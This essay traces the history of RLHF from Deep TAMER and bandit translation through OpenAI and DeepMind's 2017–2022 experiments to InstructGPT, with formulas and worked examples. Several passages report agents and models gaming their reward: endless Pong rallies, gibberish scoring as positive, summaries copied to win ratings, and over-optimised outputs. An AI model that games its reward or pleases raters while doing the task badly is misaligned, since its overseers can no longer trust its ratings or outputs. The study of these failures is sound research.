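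Deep TAMER replaced the weighted sum of hand-picked features with a deep neural network that takes the screen image as input. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training it to play the Atari game Bowling, typically giving about 1,000 feedback scores. On average it outscored its trainers after seven minutes, and by the end it outscored a professional game tester. Six of the nine trainers produced a player better than themselves. Warnell and colleagues claimed two advantages over the method of Christiano and colleagues. They said Deep TAMER needed no simulator running in the background while a person trained it, and that it learned in a few thousand steps instead of about 10 million, so a laptop was enough.

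The citation shows only that the Deep TAMER researchers knew of the other work. Deep TAMER uses scores instead of comparisons and continues a project from 2008, so they might well have built it anyway. Their description of the field is more informative, because it shows that people outside the safety field had been slow to combine deep learning with human trainers. In September 2017 they still considered the combination "largely understudied", although deep networks had been learning Atari games from the screen for several years. A deep version of COACH did not appear until 2019, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

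### Translation, summaries and conversation

Machine translation researchers separately applied learning from judgments to language. Translation systems normally learn by imitating human translations, which are expensive. Users of an online translator don't supply translations, but they could rate the ones they receive. In April 2017 Julia Kreutzer, Artem Sokolov and Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University published *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. Their system offers one translation, receives one score for it, and becomes more or less likely to produce it again. "Bandit" refers to slot machines, because a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays. The researchers simulated the scores by comparing each translation with a human one that the system never saw. Training an existing system this way on a new subject area raised its result by up to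 5.89 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé III and Jordan Boyd-Graber of the University of Maryland released a similar study in July 2017, *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. People score erratically and coarsely, and can be too harsh or too generous, so the three distorted their simulated scores in those ways, and the system still improved. Their paper came six weeks after the OpenAI and DeepMind experiment, leaving very little time for that work to have inspired it. Its abstract contains the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback", which Kaufmann and colleagues date to 2021 and later.

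Real ratings were harder to use. In 2018 Kreutzer and colleagues at eBay tried the five-star ratings that users had given to the site's translations, and found them too unreliable to produce a significant improvement. Data on how people used the site's search worked better. That year Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Riezler also collected more careful ratings of 800 translations and trained a model to predict them. Using the model's predictions as the reward raised the BLEU score by more than a point. They found five-point ratings about as reliable as pairwise comparisons and easier to learn from, which suggests that comparisons were convenient for RLHF but not necessary.

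That study combined human ratings, a learned reward, reinforcement learning and a neural network that wrote text, more than a year before OpenAI published its first RLHF results on language. It is the skeptics' strongest precedent. However, it came out almost a year after the 2017 experiment, so its date doesn't show that the group would have done the same work without that experiment. The earlier Heidelberg paper can't have drawn on the experiment, but it used neither real raters nor a learned reward.

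Summarization followed a similar course at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where Fürnkranz also worked. In 2018 Yang Gao, Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych had users choose between pairs of summaries, learned a ranking from their choices and trained a summarizer on it. They called the system APRIL, a name Akrour and colleagues had used six years earlier. In September 2019 Florian Böhm, Gao, Meyer, Gurevych and two others published *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. Other groups were training summarizers to score well on ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, and people often disliked the results. Böhm's group trained a reward on human ratings of 2,500 summaries, and people preferred the summaries of a system trained on it. OpenAI's own first results on language appeared the same month. The Darmstadt paper is weak evidence of independent discovery, because the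 2017 experiment was by then more than two years old. But it is good evidence about motive, because the group had an ordinary engineering problem, a bad metric, and learning from people was the obvious fix.

The idea of letting users reward a program in conversation is older than TAMER. Around 2001 Charles Isbell and colleagues released Cobot into an online chat room, where it used people's reactions to learn which social actions to take. MacGlashan and colleagues note that it ran into trouble because users gave less feedback over time. In November 2016 a team at LeCun's AI laboratory at Facebook published *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*. Its bot answered questions and learned from a teacher's reactions to its answers, first in simulation and then with paid online workers. Facebook had a commercial interest in chatbots and was applying reinforcement learning to human feedback on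 them half a year before the safety teams published anything on RLHF.

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Natasha Jaques and colleagues at MIT and Google recorded people's conversations with chatbots and computed rewards from signs of enjoyment, such as laughter and positive sentiment, instead of asking people for judgments. They used a KL penalty to keep the chatbot from drifting into nonsense that scored well. Jaques and another group of colleagues had already used one in late 2016, in *Sequence Tutor*, to improve programs that generated melodies and molecules. The KL penalty, part of the InstructGPT recipe, was therefore also in use outside the safety field before June 2017.

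### What nobody had put together

Before 2018, nobody inside or outside the safety field had a language model with enough knowledge to become a general assistant, which limited what human feedback could do. Fifteen comparisons can teach a network with 397 adjustable numbers an easy task, but no affordable number of comparisons could teach a network English, history and programming from nothing. Feedback could do much more once base models already contained most of that knowledge. Part of the delay before RLHF reached chatbots therefore came from the wait for better base models, and that part is weak evidence about who had the right idea.

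These studies also used few human judgments. The translation study used 800 rated translations and the Darmstadt reward used 2,500 rated summaries, while InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts with ranked outputs. Akrour and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues measured success by how few questions their programs had to ask, and Warnell and colleagues tested a single game partly because human data was hard to get. Using fewer judgments was a sensible goal for a university laboratory, but it gave nobody a reason to find out what tens of thousands of them would do, even though Facebook or eBay could easily have paid for that many.

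None of these projects was working toward a general assistant. Knox and Stone imagined people training agents to suit their own tastes, one task at a time. MacGlashan's paper is about letting people who can't program customize a robot. The translation and summarization groups wanted better translations and summaries. Facebook's question-answering bot came closest, but it learned from feedback on narrow sets of questions. Without the safety researchers, RLHF for language would probably have grown out of products like these, with a separate reward for each. Someone would still have had to decide to train one model on people's judgments of everything it was asked to do.

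## The experiments at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 to 2020

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind turned learning from human comparisons into a method that could train a language model. They began with simulated robots and Atari games, where people chose between short video clips, and then moved to text. They explained their reasons for the work in papers and announcements published years before ChatGPT existed.

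### Comparing clips

For a task such as scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write a reward in terms of a robot's sensors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward model on people's judgments of a small sample of behavior and used it to score the rest.

Three processes run at the same time. The agent, the program learning the task, acts in a simulator and adjusts its behavior to get more reward from the reward model. Meanwhile, the system shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of that behavior. The person picks the clip in which better things happen, calls a tie, or says that the clips can't be compared, in which case the system discards the pair. The reward model trains on the answers, and the agent continues learning from the updated version. As the agent improves, it gets into new situations, and the new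 comparisons cover those too.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

Only the difference between the totals matters. Statisticians have used this formula since 1952, and chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. The reward model learns by reducing a loss, which for one comparison is

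loss = −μ₁ ln P − μ₂ ln(1 − P)

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1. The values swap if the person chose clip 2, and both are ½ for a tie.

Suppose a one-legged robot should hop to the right, and each clip has only three moments. The reward model scores the moments of clip 1 at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, for a total of 2, and those of clip 2 at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, for a total of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is P = 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person picks clip 2, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss, and the adjustment is stronger when the prediction was more wrong. Picking clip 1 widens the gap between the totals with a weight of 0.27, while picking clip 2 narrows it with a weight of 0.73. After thousands of these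 adjustments, the reward model gives high scores to whatever the preferred clips have in common.

People also press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers were random, which changes the 0.73 in the example to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71. The correction matters more when the reward model is very confident. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower total, the loss is about 10 without the correction and about 3 with it, so a single mistaken answer affects training less.

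To decide which clips to show, the system trains three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows the ones on which the models' predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues called this method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Robots, Atari and a backflip

Most of the tests used tasks that already had a score. The researchers hid the score from the agent and used it only to measure how well the agent had learned. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per comparison.

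On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the real score. In one of these tasks, a robot called Ant did better with human raters than with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score. The raters had been told to favor clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the real score with a similar algorithm, because raters rewarded any progress toward passing another car. In Qbert, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On most of the games, human raters were about as useful as the program that judged by the score, or slightly worse. Each result with human raters comes from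 a single training run, so a difference on one game could be luck.

The backflip was a better test of what the method was for, because nobody had a reward function for it. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot could flip, land upright and do it again. With 800 comparisons, another robot learned to run on one leg, and with about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers gave the feedback on these tasks themselves, so the results don't show that a novice could have trained the agents.

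People judged less than 1 percent of the agent's behavior, or about 0.1 percent according to Christiano and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings. An Atari run cost around $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage. With so few judgments needed and costs this low, the objection that human judgments were too expensive to train on no longer held.

The experiments also produced an early example of an agent exploiting its reward model. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the goal. A Pong agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this.

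Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they took the same basic approach as Akrour's group and that their way of asking for preferences closely followed Wilson's. They claimed credit for making the approach work with deep networks on much harder tasks. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group using less than 10 times as much human time, because a clip takes far less time to watch than a complete attempt.

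### The reasons they gave

Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for the work in their 2017 paper. The first, which any researcher in the field could have given, is that many useful tasks have no clear reward, so a way to learn rewards would make reinforcement learning more widely useful. The second is concern about AI systems whose objectives differ from what people want, for which they cite Russell, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

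The companies' announcements focused on safety. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* presented the method as a step toward safe AI, because a slight mistake in a goal written by hand could be dangerous. DeepMind (2017) gave the same reason. Both companies may have liked being known for safety, but neither had a chatbot to promote yet.

Christiano, who already expected plain RLHF to run into trouble, gave a more specific reason for working on it in 2023. The remedies that interested him also relied on expensive human judgments, so he couldn't test any of them until someone showed that a model could learn from an affordable number of judgments. He told the interviewer Daniel Filan he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI made the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation.

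He had considered using a program in place of human raters, as Akrour's and Wilson's groups had done in their tests. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using real human feedback from the start would be more compelling. The aim was to convince other researchers, and a team with no interest in safety could have made the same decision.

### What RLHF was meant to support

In 2018 the same researchers published three proposals for scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks where people can't tell which output is better.

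Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person decides who won. A person who couldn't find the flaw in an answer alone may recognize it once the opposing system points it out. The verdict is the reward, so debate needs a way to train on a limited number of human verdicts, and RLHF provides one.

Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which a person overseeing an AI system gets several copies of the current system as assistants. Together they can handle harder questions than the person could alone, and their answers or judgments train the next version, which then supplies better assistants. Christiano hoped that the person and assistants together would always stay smarter than the system they were training.

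*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written while Leike was at DeepMind, described recursive reward modeling, a version that repeats RLHF itself. People train a first agent, A₁, with ordinary feedback. A₁ then helps them judge the work of a more capable agent, A₂, which helps them judge A₃, and so on. Without help, for example, a person training an agent to write fantasy novels would have to read every novel in full. Assistants could summarize the plot, track character development and check the grammar, all of which are easier than writing a novel.

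Leike and colleagues borrowed an analogy from the debate proposal to explain why this might work. It can take a very long time to find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start, but anyone can quickly check a route that somebody else has found. Ordinary RLHF resembles this kind of problem, which has the form

there is an *x* such that φ(*x*)

where the agent proposes *x* and the person checks φ. With an assistant, people can deal with a harder form:

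there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, φ(*x*, *y*)

A₂ proposes *x*, A₁ looks for the *y* that would cause the most trouble, and the person checks only that case. Each further assistant adds another layer.

The proposal assumes that checking is often easier than doing, and that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough. The analogy supports only the first assumption. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by A₁ would grow into large ones by the time people trained A₅. They warned that the approach might not succeed, and thought its greatest weakness might be agents that find loopholes in the reward model. Their example came from Atari experiments in which Borja Ibarz, Leike and others stopped updating a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's score for the agent kept rising while the real game score collapsed.

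Leike and colleagues also wanted to avoid an alignment tax, for the reason that Ouyang and colleagues later gave. This makes it hard to infer the researchers' motives from the method, because a safety researcher who wanted to avoid that tax would try to make RLHF cheap, simple and useful, as a product team would.

### The move to language

Christiano wanted to apply RLHF to language almost immediately. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who went on to lead the development of the first GPT model, helped him build a prototype on an older kind of neural network called an LSTM. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and a first version of amplification by the end of that year. He later said both estimates were about two and a half times too optimistic.

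Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, planning to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. By Christiano's account, Irving was even more convinced that this work should be done with language, and in 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team had to build much of its own software while others at OpenAI were still developing GPT-2.

DeepMind had less interest in language. Ngo, who worked with Leike there on early RLHF, told the physicist Steve Hsu that he was struck most by how little language work the company did. He thought its leaders believed that intelligence had to come from acting in an environment, as an animal does.

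Irving's team published its results in September 2019 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team gave both safety and capabilities reasons for working on language. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling, all safety techniques, require people and AI systems to explain complicated things to each other. The capabilities reason was that nobody can write down the goal of a conversation without the person having it. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* mentioned the safety reason, describing the aim as bringing safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

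### Keeping the text readable

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Contractors saw the beginning of a text and four continuations, and picked the best. The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new last layer that produced a score instead of a word. With four options, the 2017 formula becomes the exponential of the chosen option's score divided by the sum of all four exponentials.

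They then trained GPT-2 to maximize the score minus a KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the model's response, *r* is the reward model's score, π is the probability of that response under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the penalty is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the responses of the model in training is the KL divergence, which measures how far that model has moved from its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea of this penalty from Jaques's work on melodies and dialogue.

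In one test without the penalty, the team trained the model to write positive continuations of passages from novels. A program that had learned from Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative scored the continuations in place of people. The model answered every prompt with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the program rated 99.97 percent likely to be positive. The program had learned from real reviews, so its scores for gibberish were meaningless. A reward model trained on human choices has the same weakness, because its training data includes only text that a working language model would write.

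Ziegler and colleagues also tried rewarding variety alone, the remedy that Bengio's warning about fixed judges suggests, but the model still wrote gibberish. To keep writing English, it needed the part of the KL penalty that favors text that is probable under the starting model as well.

The best possible model under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

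Suppose that a sensible response has a score of 2 and a starting probability of one in ten, while a gibberish response has a score of 8 and a starting probability of one in a billion. With β = 1, the best model is about 250,000 times as likely to write the sensible response as the gibberish. With β = 0.1, it is about a billion billion times as likely to write the gibberish. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.33. A developer has to set β low enough for training to change the model, but high enough to keep the model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

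### Models that learned to copy

The simplest tasks went well. The team used 5,000 human choices to train GPT-2 to continue stories cheerfully or with vivid description. People preferred the cheerful continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time, and the descriptive ones 86 percent of the time. They also preferred the cheerful model to one trained on the Amazon program's scores 77 percent of the time.

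For the harder task of summarization, the team collected 60,000 choices on Reddit posts and another 60,000 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by people 96 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 84 percent on news. These numbers overstated the model's ability, and Ziegler and colleagues called them worrisome. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the text, which it did 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent on news. Raters slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences.

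The instructions told raters to penalize false statements and didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is nearly always true, and a rater can check it quickly. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from the model that copied, and found 26 and 29 of them accurate. A model trained only to imitate human summaries paraphrased more, and only 8 of its Reddit summaries and 19 of its news summaries were accurate. Its errors often came from swapping names or mixing sentences together. Copying was therefore a reasonable response to the instructions, but it wasn't what the researchers wanted. When picking the best of four options, two researchers agreed about 60 percent of the time, but a researcher and a contractor agreed only about 40 percent of the time. Random choices would agree 25 percent of the time.

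The failure was harmless, but alignment researchers had been predicting failures of this kind for years. The model earned high ratings while doing the intended task badly, and the raters did not notice. Researchers found the problem only when they read the summaries themselves.

During one overnight training run, a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward. It also altered the KL penalty in a way that kept the text fluent. Contractors had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop an assembly line.

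### Better summaries in 2020

Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team, which OpenAI called Reflection. The team tried again with larger models and closer supervision of the raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used models built like GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

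The earlier team collected raters' choices continuously during training, which made it hard to catch bad ratings in time. Stiennon and colleagues worked in large batches, gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and told them how they were doing. Raters now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time when choosing between two summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

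The recipe was close to the one OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. It used human-written summaries as the example answers and gave each whole summary one score. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model about ten times its size, trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, the figure was 43 percent.

Some of the improvement came from length, because the models had learned to write longer summaries, which people tend to like. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the model with human feedback and the one without. After correcting for length, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 65 percent of the time. The models could also summarize news articles without any training on news, nearly as well as a model trained on them. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize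 with human feedback* concluded from this that the models had learned something general about summarizing.

The team also measured how far it could optimize against a reward model. It trained a series of models with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to judge the results. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, although the reward model kept predicting that they were getting better. With the weakest penalties, people tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highly. The reward learned from people could still be optimized further than ROUGE, the older measure, which failed in the same way but sooner and at a lower level of quality.

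Stiennon and colleagues did not test RLHF against supervised fine-tuning on equally expensive examples, which matters a good deal for assigning credit. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days on one GPU, and raters spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. The team couldn't afford to have people spend the same time writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows only that RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on summaries that Reddit users had written quickly.

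"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) again gave motives that were mostly about alignment. The researchers noted that a false summary of a news article is easy to spot and does little harm, but they expected more capable systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They were "particularly interested" in tasks where people can't easily judge the output. They also listed more ordinary uses, including dialogue, translation and music. Christiano later described the paper as polishing the 2019 result until it seemed ready for use in a product.

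### The alignment case for bigger models

The models grew partly because some alignment researchers wanted them to. Ngo's *What just happened?* quotes Amodei telling the journalist Karen Hao in 2019, for her book *Empire of AI*, that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", so that people could give it feedback on those subjects. In Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, Irving recalls that the team struggled for a while to make language models follow instructions, and then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger."

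The first GPT model was mainly the work of Radford and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Amodei pushed for the step to GPT-2 and later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors. Ngo understands that, among safety researchers, Irving supported this strategy and Christiano opposed it inside the company. Ngo also believes that Amodei wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China, which would be a separate reason for the same decision.

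The argument has some merit, because a model that can't understand a sentence about fairness can't learn much from a person's opinion of it. The failure of the 2017 prototype suggests that RLHF on language needed better models. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of the reward model improved its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of comparisons added 1.1.

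But their results also show how much research was possible without the largest models. The most important comparison in the 2020 paper used a model with 1.3 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 26 times as many as the largest model the team trained with human feedback. Alignment research can explain why OpenAI needed something better than an LSTM, but it hardly explains why OpenAI needed GPT-3 by 2020. A company that only wanted more capable AI would also have built GPT-3 if it had believed that scale would work.

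### Which steps needed a safety motive

Any capable team might have come up with most of the algorithm, since the preference formula dated from 1952 and researchers outside the safety field had already used the other main parts. Replacing Akrour's weighted sum with a deep network was an obvious next step for anyone who believed that people could supply enough comparisons. The 2020 team managed its raters carefully, which is good practice for any company that buys data. Researchers don't need a safety motive to work on summarization either, as the Darmstadt group's work shows.

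A safety motive better explains the order of events. Christiano tried RLHF on language in 2017, before any language model was good enough for it to work, because amplification would need language. Irving wanted language for debate. Ziegler and colleagues tried one method on four different tasks because they wanted to know whether it worked in general, unlike the groups that wanted only better translations or summaries.

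The motive also helps explain why the work continued. By the end of 2019, OpenAI had spent more than two years on RLHF for language, and its summarizer still did worse than copying the first three sentences of the text. A product team could have used that simpler method and stopped there. Judging from its published plans, Christiano's team continued because it wanted a general way to train on human judgment, and summarization was only a test. A patient industrial laboratory might have continued too.

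Only a safety motive explains debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling, which were meant for AI systems whose work people could not judge. But the 2017, 2019 and 2020 experiments used none of the three in training. Ngo adds that Christiano's case for amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, while the experiments used reinforcement learning because it performed better. Worry about future AI therefore strongly influenced who worked on RLHF, when they started and which problems they chose, but it had little visible effect on the equations they used.

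OpenAI also released code for a small version in 2019, then all 64,832 comparisons and code for running the smaller models in 2020. Anyone who built RLHF for language after that could start from what the safety researchers had published, so later versions from other companies aren't evidence of how soon those companies would have developed it on their own.

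## From research method to product, 2021 and 2022

In 2021 OpenAI's alignment team applied RLHF to everything customers asked GPT-3 to do, rather than to a single task such as summarization. Ryan Lowe led the project with Leike, who moved from DeepMind to OpenAI that year. By the end of 2022 OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Anthropic and DeepMind had trained chatbots with RLHF too.

### Prompts from paying customers

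OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let other companies' software send text to the model. In early 2021 it added a trial version of InstructGPT, the first instruction-following model it gave its customers. This version was trained only on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), without reinforcement learning.

Contractors had to make up most of the prompts for that version, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 a plain instruction. They tended to write the beginning of a text for it to continue. Once customers had a model that accepted instructions, they sent it some, and the team used these to train later versions. The training prompts for the final InstructGPT came from both sources:

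| Stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Ouyang and colleagues took customer prompts only from a web page for trying out the models, where OpenAI notified users that it might train on what they typed. Nearly half of the prompts asked the model to write something, 11 percent asked for ideas and 8 percent were conversations. A university laboratory would have had trouble collecting prompts like these, so OpenAI's business gave its alignment team data that alignment researchers elsewhere lacked.

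The team found its contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Applicants had to flag sensitive text, rank outputs and write replies to delicate prompts, and the team favored those who agreed with the researchers at least 75 percent of the time. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, most were under 35, and the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each. Contractors agreed with one another on which output was better about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to these people, to the researchers who instructed them and to OpenAI's customers, not to human values in general. Most of those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees.

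During training, contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final tests they reversed that order, because the researchers said they cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. Since its training had favored helpfulness, InstructGPT usually did what people asked, even when that was harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues called this obedience perhaps the model's greatest limitation and left refusals for later work. A product team in a hurry might well have put helpfulness first in training too.

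### From rankings to reinforcement

Contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of *K* outputs contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine outputs gives 36 comparisons and takes little more effort than reading them. The reward model learned from these pairs using essentially the same formula as the 2017 experiment.

When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model started to memorize them, because each output appeared in as many as eight pairs. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once. Training a reward model as large as GPT-3 had proved unstable, so the team used one with 6 billion parameters to score the outputs of all three versions of InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

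The team trained the model with PPO, a general reinforcement learning algorithm that had no particular connection to alignment. John Schulman and four colleagues at OpenAI had published it in 2017. The model writes a response and receives the reward model's score, minus the KL penalty. PPO compares the result with a prediction of how well the model would do, then makes the response's words more likely if it did better than predicted and less likely if it did worse. PPO also removes the incentive to change any word's probability by more than about 20 percent in one update, which keeps training stable.

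### Which model lost to the small one

In the best-known result, contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The GPT-3 model had no supervised fine-tuning. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples.

The chart of this result is easy to misread because it compares each model with a fixed baseline, the 175-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It shows how often contractors preferred each model's outputs to the baseline's, and in the conference version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues labeled the axis "Win rate against SFT 175B". The smallest InstructGPT did better against that baseline than plain GPT-3 did, but Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that it beat the baseline.

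In *What just happened?*, Ngo quotes OpenAI's description of the result and wrongly adds in brackets that the losing GPT-3 had been "trained with supervised fine-tuning". He then uses the result against Christiano, who argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. But the losing model was plain GPT-3, which had received neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, while the smaller winning model had received both. Comparing them therefore can't show which kind of training mattered.

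In a footnote, Ngo reports an objection from the alignment researcher Beth Barnes that InstructGPT probably did well because it had been trained on the preferences of the people who judged it. Ouyang and colleagues had tested for this by hiring a second group of contractors who had supplied no training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but they came from the same two companies as the first group, so the test doesn't show what other people would have preferred.

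### How much reinforcement learning added

The best evidence on Christiano's argument comes from comparing models of the same size. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt in 71 percent, and to the supervised version of GPT-3 in 73 percent. The last result shows that reinforcement learning made a clear difference beyond supervised fine-tuning.

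The reward model's formula gives a rough way to divide the gain. Running it backward turns a percentage into a difference in score:

InstructGPT over plain GPT-3: ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.7

InstructGPT over the supervised model: ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.0

On this estimate, supervised fine-tuning accounted for about 0.7 of the 1.7 points and the later stages for the other 1.0. But the scores don't add up exactly, since the same calculation puts the supervised model roughly level with well-prompted GPT-3, while Ouyang and colleagues found that it did better.

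The two models also trained on different data. The test used customers' prompts, and the supervised model had seen example answers to only 1,430 of those, while the later stages used tens of thousands. The examples were short, too, averaging 38 tokens, or about 30 words, on the prompts that contractors wrote. Some of the 73 percent may therefore come from more and better-matched data rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The team didn't try having the contractors write more example answers in the time they spent ranking, and neither had Stiennon and colleagues for summaries. The experiment did not test Christiano's argument, which is about large numbers of *good* dialogues.

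Other tests also measured the stages separately. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. By an automatic score, plain GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers 25 percent of the time, the supervised model 27 percent and InstructGPT 69 percent. On that score, nearly all the improvement came from the later stages, but two of TruthfulQA's creators warned the team that the score exaggerated it. Human judges found improvements that Ouyang and colleagues called "small but significant". The supervised model did best on toxicity, although contractors liked its outputs least, perhaps because the outputs were very short or broken.

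The team also compared InstructGPT with two copies of GPT-3, one trained on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about a million from T0. Both collections rephrase existing language tasks as instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. Even the supervised model, trained on only 13,000 examples, did slightly better than either. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to the choice of tasks. FLAN and T0 relied on questions and classification, which are easy to grade automatically but made up only about 18 percent of what customers wanted. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the value of knowing what customers want than for the value of reinforcement learning.

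InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, though both were rare in its training data. This interested the team as alignment researchers because people can't supervise a model on every task. InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories before saying that no evidence supported them. It also hedged on questions with obvious answers, probably because contractors had rewarded modesty and the reward model learned to score hedging highly.

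### The alignment tax

The loss of ability on standard tests was an alignment tax, and the team largely removed it by mixing in GPT-3's original training text. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RLHF with original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
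| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, everyday reasoning | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The mixture adds a term to what the model maximizes:

E[r(x, y) − β ln (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[ln π(text)]

The second average is over the original training text, so a model that gets worse at predicting that text loses points. The team set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. It also tried the simpler remedy of strengthening the KL penalty, but even 100 times the usual strength didn't restore the lost scores. With the mixture, contractors liked the model's answers about as much as before. But the mixture didn't recover all the lost scores either. Without worked examples in the prompt, the score on DROP fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.2 for the final InstructGPT.

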